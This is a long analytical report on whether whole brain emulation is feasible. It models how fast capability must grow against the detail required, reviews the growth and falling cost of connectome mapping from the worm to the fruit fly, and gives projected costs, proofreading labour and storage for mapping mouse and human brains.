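Humphries doubts that people will ever fully understand the brain. They could do so only if there were a finite amount to know, scientists could physically access all of it, and they could comprehend it. If each condition independently had a 79 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be less than half. An emulation doesn't require full understanding, however, and Humphries suggests a more modest aim. Recent AI systems show that people can build programs that predict well without understanding the subject, and he thinks good predictions of brain activity and behaviour could be enough to repair a malfunctioning brain. A model that made such predictions would be a simulation, but not necessarily an emulation.

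### A model with two rates

A small model makes the dispute exact. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and neither side has proposed it. Suppose that capability, meaning the amount of brain detail that researchers can capture and model, doubles every a years. The requirement, meaning the amount of detail an emulation needs, doubles every r years. If the requirement starts out G times as large as the capability, researchers reach the goal after t years, when

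2^(t/a) = G × 2^(t/r)

Taking logarithms to base 2 and solving for t gives

t = log₂ G / (1/a − 1/r)

If r is less than or equal to a, the requirement grows at least as fast as the capability, and researchers never reach the goal. The table shows the result for a 1,000-fold gap (about ten doublings) and a capability that doubles every five years.

| Requirement | Years until researchers reach the goal |
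|---|---|
| Fixed | about 50 |
| Doubles every 20 years | about 66 |
| Doubles every 10 years | about 100 |
| Doubles every 6 years | about 300 |
| Doubles every 5 years or faster | never |

A single jump in the detail required sets progress back much less than a steady rise. If researchers found once that they needed a hundred times as much detail, and the requirement then stopped growing, the delay would be log₂ 100 × 5, or about 33 years, at a five-year doubling time. The Allen Institute has compared a synapse to a thousand transistors rather than one. A thousandfold increase would mean a delay of about 50 years, which is long but finite. Kurzweil reasons the same way about errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power, but with a faster doubling time.

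Allen and Greaves concede that the brain is finite. If the requirement can therefore rise by no more than a factor of a million in total, the brake delays exponential progress by at most 100 years, however fast the requirement rises. For a longer delay, they need their other premise, that understanding does not grow exponentially. If capability grew linearly, adding its starting amount again every five years, closing the 1,000-fold gap would take about 5,000 years. A hundredfold rise in the requirement would then multiply that time to 500,000 years, whereas under exponential growth it would only add a fixed number of years.

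The model assumes that the requirement grows with time, whereas under the complexity brake it grows with knowledge. If researchers find that an emulation needs twice as much detail each time their capability quadruples, then r is twice a, and the goal is 100 years away instead of 50. If they find that it needs twice as much detail each time their capability doubles, they never catch up, and more money does not help, because faster research also uncovers the extra requirements sooner.

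Nobody knows how large the initial gap is. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares such goals to the great unsolved problems of mathematics, where even the best people could say little about how far they were from a proof. He adds that scientists may discover that uploading a brain was the wrong goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, replied in the comments that not knowing how far away a goal is is not evidence that it is far. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight still looked fifty years off or impossible when it was five years away.

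### The cruxes

Four questions about the evidence determine which version of the model is closest to the truth.

1. Are the measured curves exponential? The formula assumes that capability keeps doubling at a constant rate, through changes of method and not just within one. If growth in mapping, recording or simulation slows down, every later surprise costs more time than the table implies.

2. Do the curves carry over to mammals? Mouse brains have far more tissue per neuron than fly brains, so a doubling time measured on worms and flies may be too short for mice and people.

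3. Does wiring predict function? If a model built mainly from a connectome can predict recordings that its builders did not use, copying needs little knowledge beyond the map, and the speed of mapping largely sets the date. If it cannot, the date depends on how fast researchers learn what the neurons do.

4. Has the required detail grown? A longer list of known facts about neurons is not enough to show this. The requirement rises only when modellers find that leaving a feature out makes their predictions worse, and the complexity brake needs such findings to keep coming about as fast as the tools improve.

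## How fast wiring diagrams have grown and become cheaper

The largest connectome had 302 neurons in 1986 and 166,700 in 2026, an average of one doubling every 4.4 years. Most of that growth came between 2020 and 2024, after more than three decades with almost none. The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen by an estimated factor of 165, but that estimate is based on even fewer maps than the growth rate.

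### Five landmark maps

Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The neuron counts for the worm, larva and male fly, and the labour figure for the male fly, come from MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. The other hemibrain and male fly counts come from *A connectomics milestone*, by two Google researchers (Januszewski and Jain, 2026).

| Map | Published | Images first reported | Neurons | Synapses | Human labour |
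|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 1986 | 1986 | 302 | about 5,000 | 15 years from start to finish |
| Hemibrain (half of a female fly's brain) | 2020 | 2020 | about 25,000 | 21 million | 50–100 person-years |
| Fly larva (brain) | 2023 | 2015 | about 3,000 | – | – |
| Female fly (brain), known as FlyWire | 2024 | 2018 | about 139,000 | over 50 million | 33 person-years |
| Male fly (brain and nerve cord) | 2026 | 2025 | 166,700 | 125 million | 44 person-years |

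The worm's 15 years are elapsed time, so they can't be compared with the person-years in the other rows. The male fly's map has two possible dates. It first appeared in October 2025 in a preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), and *Cell* published the final version by Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, on 3 September 2026.

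Imaging was probably not the slowest step for the larva or for FlyWire. The larva's images appeared eight years before its map, and the images of the female brain that FlyWire mapped appeared six years before its map. Today's fastest electron microscopes, which scan with 91 beams at once, average 100 to 200 million voxels a second, including downtime. At that rate, imaging the 40 trillion voxels of a fly brain would take two to five days. The fly teams used other instruments, but even with a much slower microscope, imaging would have taken far less time than tracing the neurons.

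### From coloured pens to neural networks

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge mapped the worm's nervous system by hand. Their computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, was too weak for the job, so they traced each neuron through printed micrographs with coloured pens. Their map combines sections from several worms, which they could justify because worms' nervous systems are so alike.

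Researchers learned to map connectomes faster long before they mapped larger ones. Later teams produced about ten more worm datasets, and specialised software made the work several orders of magnitude faster. A chart of the largest connectome doesn't show this progress, because each new worm map still has about 300 neurons.

In 2018, a team imaged the whole brain of a female fly and traced 120 of its neurons, taking an average of 11.2 hours for each. At that pace, tracing all 139,000 neurons would have taken about 780 person-years. The FlyWire project did it in 33 person-years using the same images, so the 24-fold saving must have come from the software and how people used it, rather than from a better microscope.

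Automatic segmentation was the main change. Flood-filling networks, a type of neural network developed at Google, take their name from the tool in paint programs that fills an enclosed area with colour. Many earlier methods first marked the cell membranes and then grouped the voxels between them into cells, so a gap in a stained membrane could join two neurons. A flood-filling network combines the two steps and traces one cell at a time:

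1. The program picks a starting voxel inside a cell.
2. The network receives a small block of the image around that voxel, along with a record of the voxels it has already assigned to the cell. It estimates how likely each voxel in the block is to belong to the same cell.
3. Where the cell appears to continue past the edge of the block, the program moves the block in that direction and repeats the estimate with the updated record.
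4. When the cell stops growing, the program picks a new starting voxel in tissue it has not yet assigned.

Because the network's input includes the shape traced so far, it can often follow a fibre through a faint or damaged stretch. But the program has to process overlapping blocks for every cell, which takes a lot of computing.

Google released a fully automated reconstruction of a female fly brain in 2019. A year later, Google and its partners released the hemibrain, a reconstruction that people had checked. Its team imaged the sample with an ion beam, which gives finer resolution in depth and makes fibres easier to follow from one layer to the next.

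Janelia, the American research campus that led the male fly project, reports in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) that the map used the same combination of ion-beam imaging and segmentation by Google. FlyWire, which began at Princeton, used a different kind of neural network. Flood-filling networks therefore segmented the hemibrain and the male fly, but the wider advance was segmentation by neural networks of several designs. Software has also improved alignment, reducing true misalignments to 0.06 per cent of image pairs in some datasets.

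The male fly's map is only slightly larger than FlyWire, but it covers more of the animal. It is the first to include a brain and nerve cord joined by an intact neck, so researchers can follow a pathway from the eyes to the legs in one individual.

### Doubling times

The doubling time depends heavily on which two maps one compares. The table uses whole calendar years.

| First map | Last map | Growth in neurons | Doubling time |
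|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | Male fly, 2026 | × 552 | 4.4 years |
| Worm, 1986 | Hemibrain, 2020 | × 83 | 5.3 years |
| Hemibrain, 2020 | FlyWire, 2024 | × 5.6 | 1.6 years |
| Hemibrain, 2020 | Male fly, 2026 | × 6.7 | 2.2 years |
| FlyWire, 2024 | Male fly, 2026 | × 1.2 | 7.7 years |

Small choices about dates change the short-run figures. Counting from January 2020 to September 2026 raises the 2.2-year figure to 2.4 years. Dating the male fly map by its preprint cuts the 7.7-year figure to 3.9 years.

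Even the 20 per cent growth since 2024 comes from including the male fly's nerve cord, which contains about 33,000 neurons. His brain alone has about 134,000, slightly fewer than the female brain in FlyWire, so the record for brains has not grown since 2024.

The choice of which maps to include matters just as much. The hemibrain is only part of a brain, so a list of complete brains would go from the worm to the larva in 2023 and then to FlyWire in 2024. On that list, the doubling time is 11 years over the 37 years between the worm and the larva, and about nine weeks over the year between the larva and FlyWire, and neither figure is useful for forecasting.

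In 2019, the largest complete map was still a worm's. If growth had been steadily exponential, doubling every 4.4 years, the largest map that year would have had about 55,000 neurons. On a logarithmic chart, the record shows a long flat stretch, a steep climb and another flat stretch, rather than a straight line.

One reason is that laboratories choose from a limited range of well-studied animals. A larval zebrafish has only about 100,000 neurons, so the first complete map of a vertebrate brain could appear without breaking the record for the number of neurons mapped. Maps of bees and other larger insects could fill part of the gap between the fly and the mouse. Extending the trend to a mouse's 70 million neurons takes about 19 years at the doubling time since the hemibrain, 38 years at the 40-year average, and 67 years at the doubling time between the two latest maps.

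Other measures give different rates. The step from a whole worm (0.002 cubic millimetres) to the male fly's nervous system (0.054) implies that mapped volume doubled every 8.4 years and synapse counts every 2.7 years. Synapse counts more than doubled between FlyWire and the male fly, while neuron counts barely rose. The male's nerve cord accounts for some of this increase, since a separate map of a female's nerve cord contains about 45 million synapses. Subtracting that many still leaves the male brain with around 80 million, compared with about 50 million in FlyWire. The two teams probably detected and counted synapses differently, so the increase is weak evidence of progress.

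*How many neurons are in the fly brain?*, from the online database Virtual Fly Brain, warns that the database's number of images is not a substitute for the number of neurons. The database holds 315,430 images from the male fly, almost twice the fly's number of neurons, and 69,578 from the hemibrain, nearly three times its number. Comparing one project's image count with another's neuron count could create a false doubling or hide a real one.

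### Cost per neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron and that recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron, both in 2025 dollars. These figures cover everything from preparing the tissue to proofreading. On these estimates, the cost per neuron fell 165-fold over 39 years, halving about every 5.3 years, or dropping by 12 per cent a year.

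The estimate is based on little data. The cost curve uses best estimates for three efforts (the worm, the fly and the zebrafish) and experts' views of current costs. In the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) disclose that they used language models to help extract data from papers, and say they checked the results.

The zebrafish figure is also partly a forecast. Several groups have imaged whole larval brains, but in September 2026 Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread map as upcoming. If the remaining proofreading takes longer than expected, the cost per neuron will rise.

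The projects also differ in what they record about each neuron. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) describes a zebrafish dataset that combines electron microscopy with fluorescent labels that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory neurons. The worm map had no such labels. A fall in cost per neuron therefore understates progress where the newer maps contain more information about each cell.

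The long-run rate is fairly robust despite all this, because errors at either end matter less over a long period. If the true fall were half or twice as large as estimated, the halving time would be 6.1 or 4.7 years instead of 5.3. Three projects are too few to show whether costs fell steadily or whether most of the drop came after 2018, when automatic segmentation took over.

The project's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), shows costs heading towards $1 per neuron by 2030. Getting there from $100 in 2025 would require costs to halve every nine months, seven times as fast as the historical average. At the historical rate, the cost per neuron would still be about $52 in 2030 and would not reach $1 until about 2060. The projection therefore depends on new methods working as hoped.

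The cost per neuron has fallen, but the total cost of record-breaking maps has risen because the maps have grown so much larger. At $16,500 per neuron, mapping the worm cost about $5 million in today's money. At $100 per neuron, mapping a larval zebrafish would cost about $10 million, and mapping the male fly's nervous system would cost about $17 million.

It is also unclear how much of the $100 pays for proofreading. Schons writes that proofreading easily costs 50 times as much as sample preparation, imaging and processing combined. For a small brain at $100 per neuron, proofreading would then cost about $98 per neuron. A fly neuron takes about half an hour to proofread, which implies a wage of nearly $200 an hour, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues assume $10 an hour for outsourced proofreaders. Schons's ratio fits large mouse neurons, which can take 40 hours each, much better than fly neurons.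 In small brains, equipment, computing and specialist staff probably account for much more of the cost than the ratio implies.

### Proofreading time per neuron

Labour avoids some of these problems, because hours need no adjustment for inflation or wages. The table converts person-years at 2,000 hours each.

| Project | Hours of labour | Neurons | Time per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual tracing in the female brain, 2018 | about 1,340 | 120 | 11.2 hours |
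| Hemibrain, 2020 | 100,000–200,000 | about 25,000 | 4–8 hours |
| FlyWire, 2024 | 66,000 | about 139,000 | 28 minutes |
| Male fly, 2026 | 88,000 | 166,700 | 32 minutes |

The hemibrain range is wide because nobody has a precise total for its labour. Zanichelli and colleagues also count only a little over 22,000 neurons, which would raise the range to between 4.5 and 9 hours. Many of those neurons extend beyond the imaged block, so the hemibrain team did not have to trace them in full. Even so, labour per neuron fell by a factor of 8 to 17 between the hemibrain and FlyWire, halving roughly every year.

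Zanichelli and colleagues give a lower figure for FlyWire, 19 minutes per neuron, alongside the total of 33 person-years. At 19 minutes each, 139,000 neurons would take about 44,000 hours, so a person-year would have to be only about 1,340 hours for the two figures to match. The 19-minute figure probably describes an early sample of neurons. It comes from a 2021 paper, three years before FlyWire was complete, so it cannot be an average for the finished brain. For the whole map, 28 minutes per neuron is the better estimate.

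Among finished fly maps, labour per neuron has stopped falling. The male fly map took about 12 per cent more time per neuron than FlyWire, but that difference is too small to count as a real increase. The male map's 44 years of labour cover the whole reconstruction and may include work that FlyWire's 33 years of proofreading leave out, such as labelling cell types. The male map also includes neurons that run through the neck between the brain and the nerve cord, and the software has more chances to make errors along long fibres.

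A finished map also lags behind the technology, because most of the labour on it predates the latest tools. Januszewski and Jain say that mapping a fly still takes years of human effort, and that synthetic training examples have since made PATHFINDER, Google's newer tracing system, faster and more accurate. The next fly maps should show whether that saves labour. By October 2025, Janelia had imaged a female fly's nervous system and begun to reconstruct it. If that map takes well under half an hour of labour per neuron, the decline in labour will have resumed.

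## Whether a mouse brain can be mapped, and at what cost

Existing electron microscopes could photograph a whole mouse brain in about five years. Having people correct the errors that software makes when tracing the neurons would cost more than the imaging, and estimates of the total cost range from $100 million to more than $20 billion. Most of what researchers know about this correction work comes from two samples of cortex, one from a mouse and one from a woman, each about a cubic millimetre.

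### Two cubic millimetres of cortex

The mouse sample, called MICrONS after the project that produced it, comes from the visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team first used calcium imaging to record about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched films. The team then cut the tissue into almost 28,000 slices, with people watching the cutting machine in shifts for 12 days so they could stop it before it ruined several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes took six months to image the slices and produced 2 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

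Software detected 524 million synapses in the block, which contains about 120,000 neurons according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A knife change during cutting split the block in two, and the team has proofread only within the larger part, which has 84,035 separately segmented neurons. By September 2024, people and automatic tools had made more than a million corrections there, but only 1,433 of the neurons had proofread axons, and some of those axons were incomplete.

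*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) maps a piece of temporal cortex from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Her surgeons had removed it to reach the source of her seizures underneath. The tissue looked normal under a light microscope, but the researchers could not rule out that the disease or its treatment had altered the fine structure. The sample contains about 57,000 cells, including about 16,000 neurons, according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*. Most of the others are glia, the brain's supporting cells.

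| | Mouse visual cortex | Human temporal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 0.93 mm³ | 1.05 mm³ |
| Raw data | 2 petabytes | 1.4 petabytes |
| Neurons | about 120,000 | about 16,000 |
| Synapses detected | 524 million | 150 million |
| Neurons proofread | 1,433 (1.7% of those in the larger part) | 104 (0.65%) |
| Corrections | 100–1,000 per axon | about 760 per neuron |
| Estimated labour | 7–100 hours per axon | 50–75 hours per neuron |

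The labour figures are estimated from the number of corrections. Bae and colleagues report that a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 edits a week when extending axons, or one every four to six minutes in a 40-hour week. At that pace, 100 to 1,000 edits take about 7 to 100 hours. Schons's figure of 40 hours or more for a complex mouse neuron falls within that range. The human neurons needed an average of 504 split corrections and 257 merge corrections each, which would take 50 to 75 hours if each correction took as long as in the mouse.

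Even after these hours of proofreading, the neuron is incomplete, because the block contains only part of it and most long axons continue beyond the edge. Proofreading a neuron's shape also does not restore synapses that the software missed. In the mouse sample, it missed about 11 per cent of synapses. In the human sample, it missed 11 per cent of excitatory synapses and 35 per cent of inhibitory ones.

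### Why mammalian neurons are harder to trace

The main reason for the difference is the length of mouse axons. Thin fibres alone do not explain it, because fly neurons are much finer than mouse neurons. In the MICrONS sample, a block about a millimetre across, one excitatory axon winds for 18.9 millimetres and makes 2,483 synapses, and the longest inhibitory axon runs for 32.3 millimetres.

The longer an axon is, the more chances the software has to make an error. *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs* reports that the segmentation of long axons in another block of mouse brain averaged 108 micrometres between errors. At that rate, an axon of 18.9 millimetres would contain about 175 errors. If the errors occurred at random, only about one in 10,000 millimetre-long stretches would be free of them.

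Dendrites are much easier to reconstruct than axons. When Bae and colleagues compared automatic segmentation with proofread dendrites, 99 per cent of the inputs that the software had assigned to a neuron were correct. The software also traced inhibitory axons more completely than excitatory ones, probably because they are slightly thicker. Most of the labour therefore goes into excitatory axons, which carry signals between distant parts of the cortex.

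Errors in mapping one neuron also spoil the maps of the neurons connected to it. Bae and colleagues describe a neuron whose axon and dendrites had been proofread. Of its 1,412 output synapses, 359 still led to orphan fragments, pieces of dendrite that the software had not attached to any cell body. Identifying the neurons that received those signals would require more work on the other side of the synapse.

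Tuning the software to join fragments more readily reduces splits but adds merges. Shapson-Coe and colleagues produced two versions of the human segmentation. The version that joined fragments more readily needed 238 split corrections and 400 merge corrections per neuron. The other needed 504 and 257, about a fifth more corrections in total. The team still chose the second version as the starting point for proofreading by volunteers. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires software that identifies more accurately which fragments belong together.

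Damage to the tissue also causes errors. Folds in the slices were the main cause of reconstruction errors in the MICrONS sample, and slices of a whole mouse brain would be about ten times as wide. *The Mind of a Mouse*, a commentary that proposes mapping the whole brain, also lists staining nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue evenly and cutting it without losses among the unsolved problems.

### The Wellcome estimate

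In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, estimated the cost, time and labour needed to map a mouse brain by electron microscopy. Schons's Asimov Press essay gives Wellcome's figures for imaging, proofreading and total time. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adds the cost of alignment and segmentation, and Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* gives the labour required.

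| Stage | Cost | Time and resources |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | 20 electron microscopes for about 5 years |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | about 100,000 person-years, over 7–15 years |
| Total | $8–22 billion | up to 17 years |

Proofreading accounts for 88 to 95 per cent of the total cost, so even free microscopes would reduce it only slightly. The estimates for the different stages are only loosely consistent. At Payne's rate of $2 billion a year, 7 to 15 years of proofreading would cost $14–30 billion. If proofreading takes the full 15 years, some stages must overlap for the project to finish within 17.

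The estimate may be too low. At 2,000 hours each, 100,000 person-years are 200 million hours, or about 2.9 hours for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons. The MICrONS proofreaders needed at least 7 hours for just the part of an axon inside the block. Schons puts the cost of proofreading alone at about $1,000 per rodent neuron, which comes to $70 billion for a mouse brain, more than three times the top of Wellcome's range. The average neuron probably takes less work than a large cortical cell, because more than half of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are small.

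By contrast, Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that E11 Bio expects to map a mouse brain in five years for $100 million, a hundredth of the $10 billion the article attributes to Wellcome. Schons's forecast, which relies on expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER, is also five years and $100 million.

### Expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy could make imaging cheaper because light microscopes cost less than electron microscopes. The best demonstration on mammalian tissue used a method called LICONN. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* describes a test on a piece of mouse cortex measuring 396 by 109 by 22 micrometres, or about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. A gel enlarged the tissue about 15 times in each direction. A microscope that scans some 300 points at once then imaged it in 6.5 hours, with voxels equivalent to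 9.7 by 9.7 by 25.9 nanometres in the original tissue. Individual axons and dendrites were clearly distinguishable in the images.

At the same speed, one such microscope would take about 390 years to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. Wellcome's plan requires about 100 microscope-years, so LICONN's instrument is slower than the electron microscopes it would replace. LICONN could still be cheaper if a laboratory could buy enough of its microscopes. They would also have to image the whole expanded brain, which would have a volume of about 1.8 litres.

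Payne proposes a faster design, the light-sheet microscope, which illuminates a thin plane of tissue at a time. He says it can match the resolution and speed of electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost. Zanichelli and colleagues are more cautious. They report that light microscopes have imaged whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes can, but at lower resolution. The dense reconstructions come from separate work on highly expanded tissue. The saving in imaging costs depends on combining that speed with dense reconstruction.

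### Protein barcodes

E11 Bio's method, PRISM, lets software match the two sides of a broken fibre by barcode instead of by shape. Researchers genetically alter neurons so that each makes a random combination of small protein tags, which fill the cell and serve as its barcode. They expand the tissue, stain it for a few tags at a time, and image it after each round of staining.

The version that E11 Bio announced in December 2024 used 18 tags. Since a cell either has a tag or lacks it, there are 2^18, or 262,144, possible combinations, or barcodes. A mouse has hundreds of times as many neurons, but the software only has to distinguish between the ones near a break. Suppose a broken fibre has 1,000 candidate continuations and all barcodes are equally common. The chance that at least one wrong candidate shares the fibre's barcode is then about 0.4 per cent. In practice, some tags will be more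 common than others and the microscope will misread some, so mistakes would be more frequent.

The evidence at the announcement was thin. Payne says that in a pilot study in part of the mouse hippocampus, barcodes significantly improved segmentation compared with greyscale images, but he gives no error rate. He also writes that much work remains before the method can remove proofreading as the bottleneck.

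His timetable is easier to check. E11 Bio aimed to increase both the volume of tissue and the variety of barcodes about tenfold every year and reach a whole mouse brain within five years, a 100,000-fold increase in volume. At that rate, the company would have to be mapping about half a cubic millimetre by December 2026 to reach 500 cubic millimetres by December 2029.

### PATHFINDER

PATHFINDER, from Google, aims to reduce tracing errors through better software and works on ordinary electron-microscope images. It first divides the image into neuron fragments and lists the ways neighbouring fragments might fit together. A neural network trained on thousands of human-verified neurons then scores each proposed shape. The network has learned how real neurons branch, curve and taper, so it can reject a join that looks reasonable at the point of contact but would produce an implausible cell.

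Google tested PATHFINDER on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex. The system made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier software, so proofreading was up to 84 times as fast as earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain. The images came from an ion-beam technique with finer depth resolution than the 40-nanometre slices of the MICrONS sample, so PATHFINDER may save less labour on such slices.

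Schons's figure of 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour almost certainly refers to human work rather than computing time, which a laboratory could shorten by adding processors. The figure is exactly 84 times 800, and 800 cubic micrometres an hour is a realistic speed for proofreading without the new software. The labour on the male fly's map works out at about 600 cubic micrometres an hour.

### Whether $100 million is enough

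*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) puts the volume of a mouse brain at about 500 cubic millimetres, or 500 billion cubic micrometres. At 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, proofreading the whole brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. That is about six minutes per neuron, compared with about half an hour in the latest fly maps.

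This is a large improvement, though smaller than 84-fold when measured against Wellcome's estimate. That estimate of 100,000 person-years implies a speed of 2,500 cubic micrometres an hour, about three times the speed Google used for comparison, so PATHFINDER would cut the labour Wellcome estimated by a factor of 27.

If the whole $100 million went on proofreading, it would pay about $13 an hour. But the other stages also cost money, even on E11 Bio's assumptions. Payne expects light microscopes to cut the cost of imaging to a tenth, or $20–30 million, and segmentation to become 10 to 100 times cheaper, at $8–80 million. Together, imaging and segmentation would cost $28–110 million. That would leave at most $72 million for proofreading, or less than $10 an hour, and at the high end of the estimates it would leave nothing.

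The next table shows how many times faster proofreading would have to be than PATHFINDER's measured speed. The lowest rate, $10 an hour, is the one Zanichelli and colleagues assume. The other two come from Wellcome's totals, which presumably include more than wages.

| Cost of an hour's proofreading | If $72 million is available | If $25 million is available |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | no further gain | 3 times faster |
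| $35 | 3.6 times faster | 10 times faster |
| $105 | 11 times faster | 31 times faster |

A tenfold gain is plausible, given how much faster proofreading became between the hemibrain and FlyWire. But the calculation already combines the best results of methods that laboratories have tested separately. Google measured PATHFINDER's speed on electron-microscope images, while the saving in imaging costs requires light microscopes. If PATHFINDER performs worse on light-microscope images of expanded tissue, barcodes will have to compensate.

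A laboratory could avoid that risk by keeping its electron microscopes. It would then pay $200–300 million for imaging, $8–80 million for segmentation if Payne's savings apply to it, and $74–260 million for proofreading at $10 to $35 an hour, for a total of roughly $280–640 million. Later in his essay, Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions, assuming that proofreading becomes basically automatic, and that each one after that would cost tens of millions. A few hundred million dollars is therefore easier to defend than $100 million, and it is still a small fraction of Wellcome's estimate.

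All these calculations assume that labour grows in proportion to volume. This is reasonable for the number of errors, since a cubic millimetre contains a similar length of fibre whichever cells it belongs to. But a whole brain may require greater accuracy than a block, because an axon that crosses the brain has many more places where a single uncorrected split would remove all its distant connections from the map.

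### Storing an exabyte

A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 500 million billion voxels of 10 nanometres a side. At two bytes each, they fill an exabyte, or 1,000 petabytes, the figure that both Zanichelli and colleagues and *The Mind of a Mouse* give. Wellcome's figure of about 500 petabytes corresponds to one byte per voxel. Existing samples take up 1.4 to 2 petabytes per cubic millimetre, which supports this range, since a whole brain at that density would fill 700 to 1,000 petabytes.

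Payne writes that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, ten times E11 Bio's whole budget. He therefore wants computers to process and compress the images as they arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues report that AI-based compression has reduced storage by a factor of up to 128. At that maximum, an exabyte would shrink to about 8 petabytes, four times the raw data of the MICrONS sample.

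Compression on that scale makes storage a modest expense, provided that fibres can still be traced afterwards. But if a laboratory discards the original images, later software can recover only what the compressed version retains. This matters because laboratories have repeatedly improved old maps by running new software on the original images, as the FlyWire project did with images taken years earlier.

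### The ten-cubic-millimetre projects

The next step up is a block of about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse brain. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health began a programme called BRAIN CONNECTS. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Google Research is also working on a small part of the mouse brain, and compares the effort to the early Human Genome Project, when scientists spent years on a small portion of the genome while improving their machines.

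In Britain, Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* (2024) announced a grant for work on complete vertebrate brains, with the mouse as a later goal. Wellcome's report recommends allowing 10 to 15 years for the mouse, which would finish the work between 2033 and 2038. The larger blocks were still unfinished in 2026. Schons's essay of that year describes the 2028 target as a future goal and the MICrONS team as still proofreading its cubic millimetre.

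A densely proofread block of 10 cubic millimetres would test the cost claims better than any projection. At PATHFINDER's measured speed, proofreading it would take about 150,000 hours, or 74 person-years, less than twice the labour that went into the male fly's map. At the older speed of 800 cubic micrometres an hour, it would take more than 6,000 person-years, which no laboratory could fund. If one of these projects publishes such a block within a few years, the software must have achieved most of the promised gain in speed.

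### From a mouse to a human brain

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning a mouse brain by electron microscopy would take 80 microscope-years, and that a human brain, 2,400 times as large, would take about 190,000. Scanning the human brain in ten years would require 19,000 of today's fastest microscopes. The essay also estimates that scanning would cost on the order of $100 billion.

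Schons reaches a similar figure for the first complete human map by multiplying the price of a mouse map by 1,000. That factor is too low, because imaging and storage grow with volume, and a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. At that ratio, the human map would cost $240 billion if the mouse map cost $100 million, and close to $1 trillion if the mouse map cost a few hundred million.

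Proofreading grows just as fast. At PATHFINDER's speed, proofreading a human brain would take about 18 billion hours, or 9 million person-years. At $10 an hour, that would cost around $180 billion, or roughly $2 per neuron. Schons calculates that mapping a human connectome for a billion dollars would require a total cost of one cent per neuron, so proofreading alone would have to become at least 200 times cheaper. In practice, people could check only a small sample of the software's work.

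Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that storage would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes). At Payne's price for the mouse, the raw images would cost more than $2 trillion to keep. With 128-fold compression, they would still cost almost $20 billion.

Protein barcodes are also much harder to use in people. Neurons have to make the barcodes themselves, so researchers would need to introduce the genes for them throughout the brain while the person was alive. A donated brain could go through the same expansion and imaging as a mouse's, but it would have no barcodes. A human map would therefore depend more on software that traces neurons by shape, as PATHFINDER does, or on a way of labelling cells after death.

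## The size of simulations and the shortage of recordings

By 2023, a Chinese computing cluster had run as many model neurons as a human brain contains. Researchers can record only about 1 per cent of a living mouse's neurons at once. The largest simulations therefore contain billions of neurons whose activity nobody can check against recordings, and their size reflects advances in computing more than knowledge of the brain.

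### What Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project delivered

The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain. In 2013 the European Union launched the larger Human Brain Project, with related goals and roughly €1 billion to spend over a decade. Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data, but says that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. Blue Brain's published models cover parts of a rat's brain. One of them has 4.2 million neurons, about 2 per cent of the roughly 200 million in a whole rat brain. The project's founder had also promised a digital human brain within a decade, but it was never built.

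No laboratory had mapped a rat's wiring, so Blue Brain had to assume which neurons connect. Every rodent model since has had the same problem, because the largest densely imaged piece of rodent brain is still about a cubic millimetre.

The Human Brain Project had more success building tools. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the project's aim as a digital infrastructure for neuroscience, and mentions SpiNNaker, a computer designed to run spiking neurons, and NEST, a program for simulating networks of point neurons. Researchers have used such tools to simulate local circuits and networks of several brain regions.

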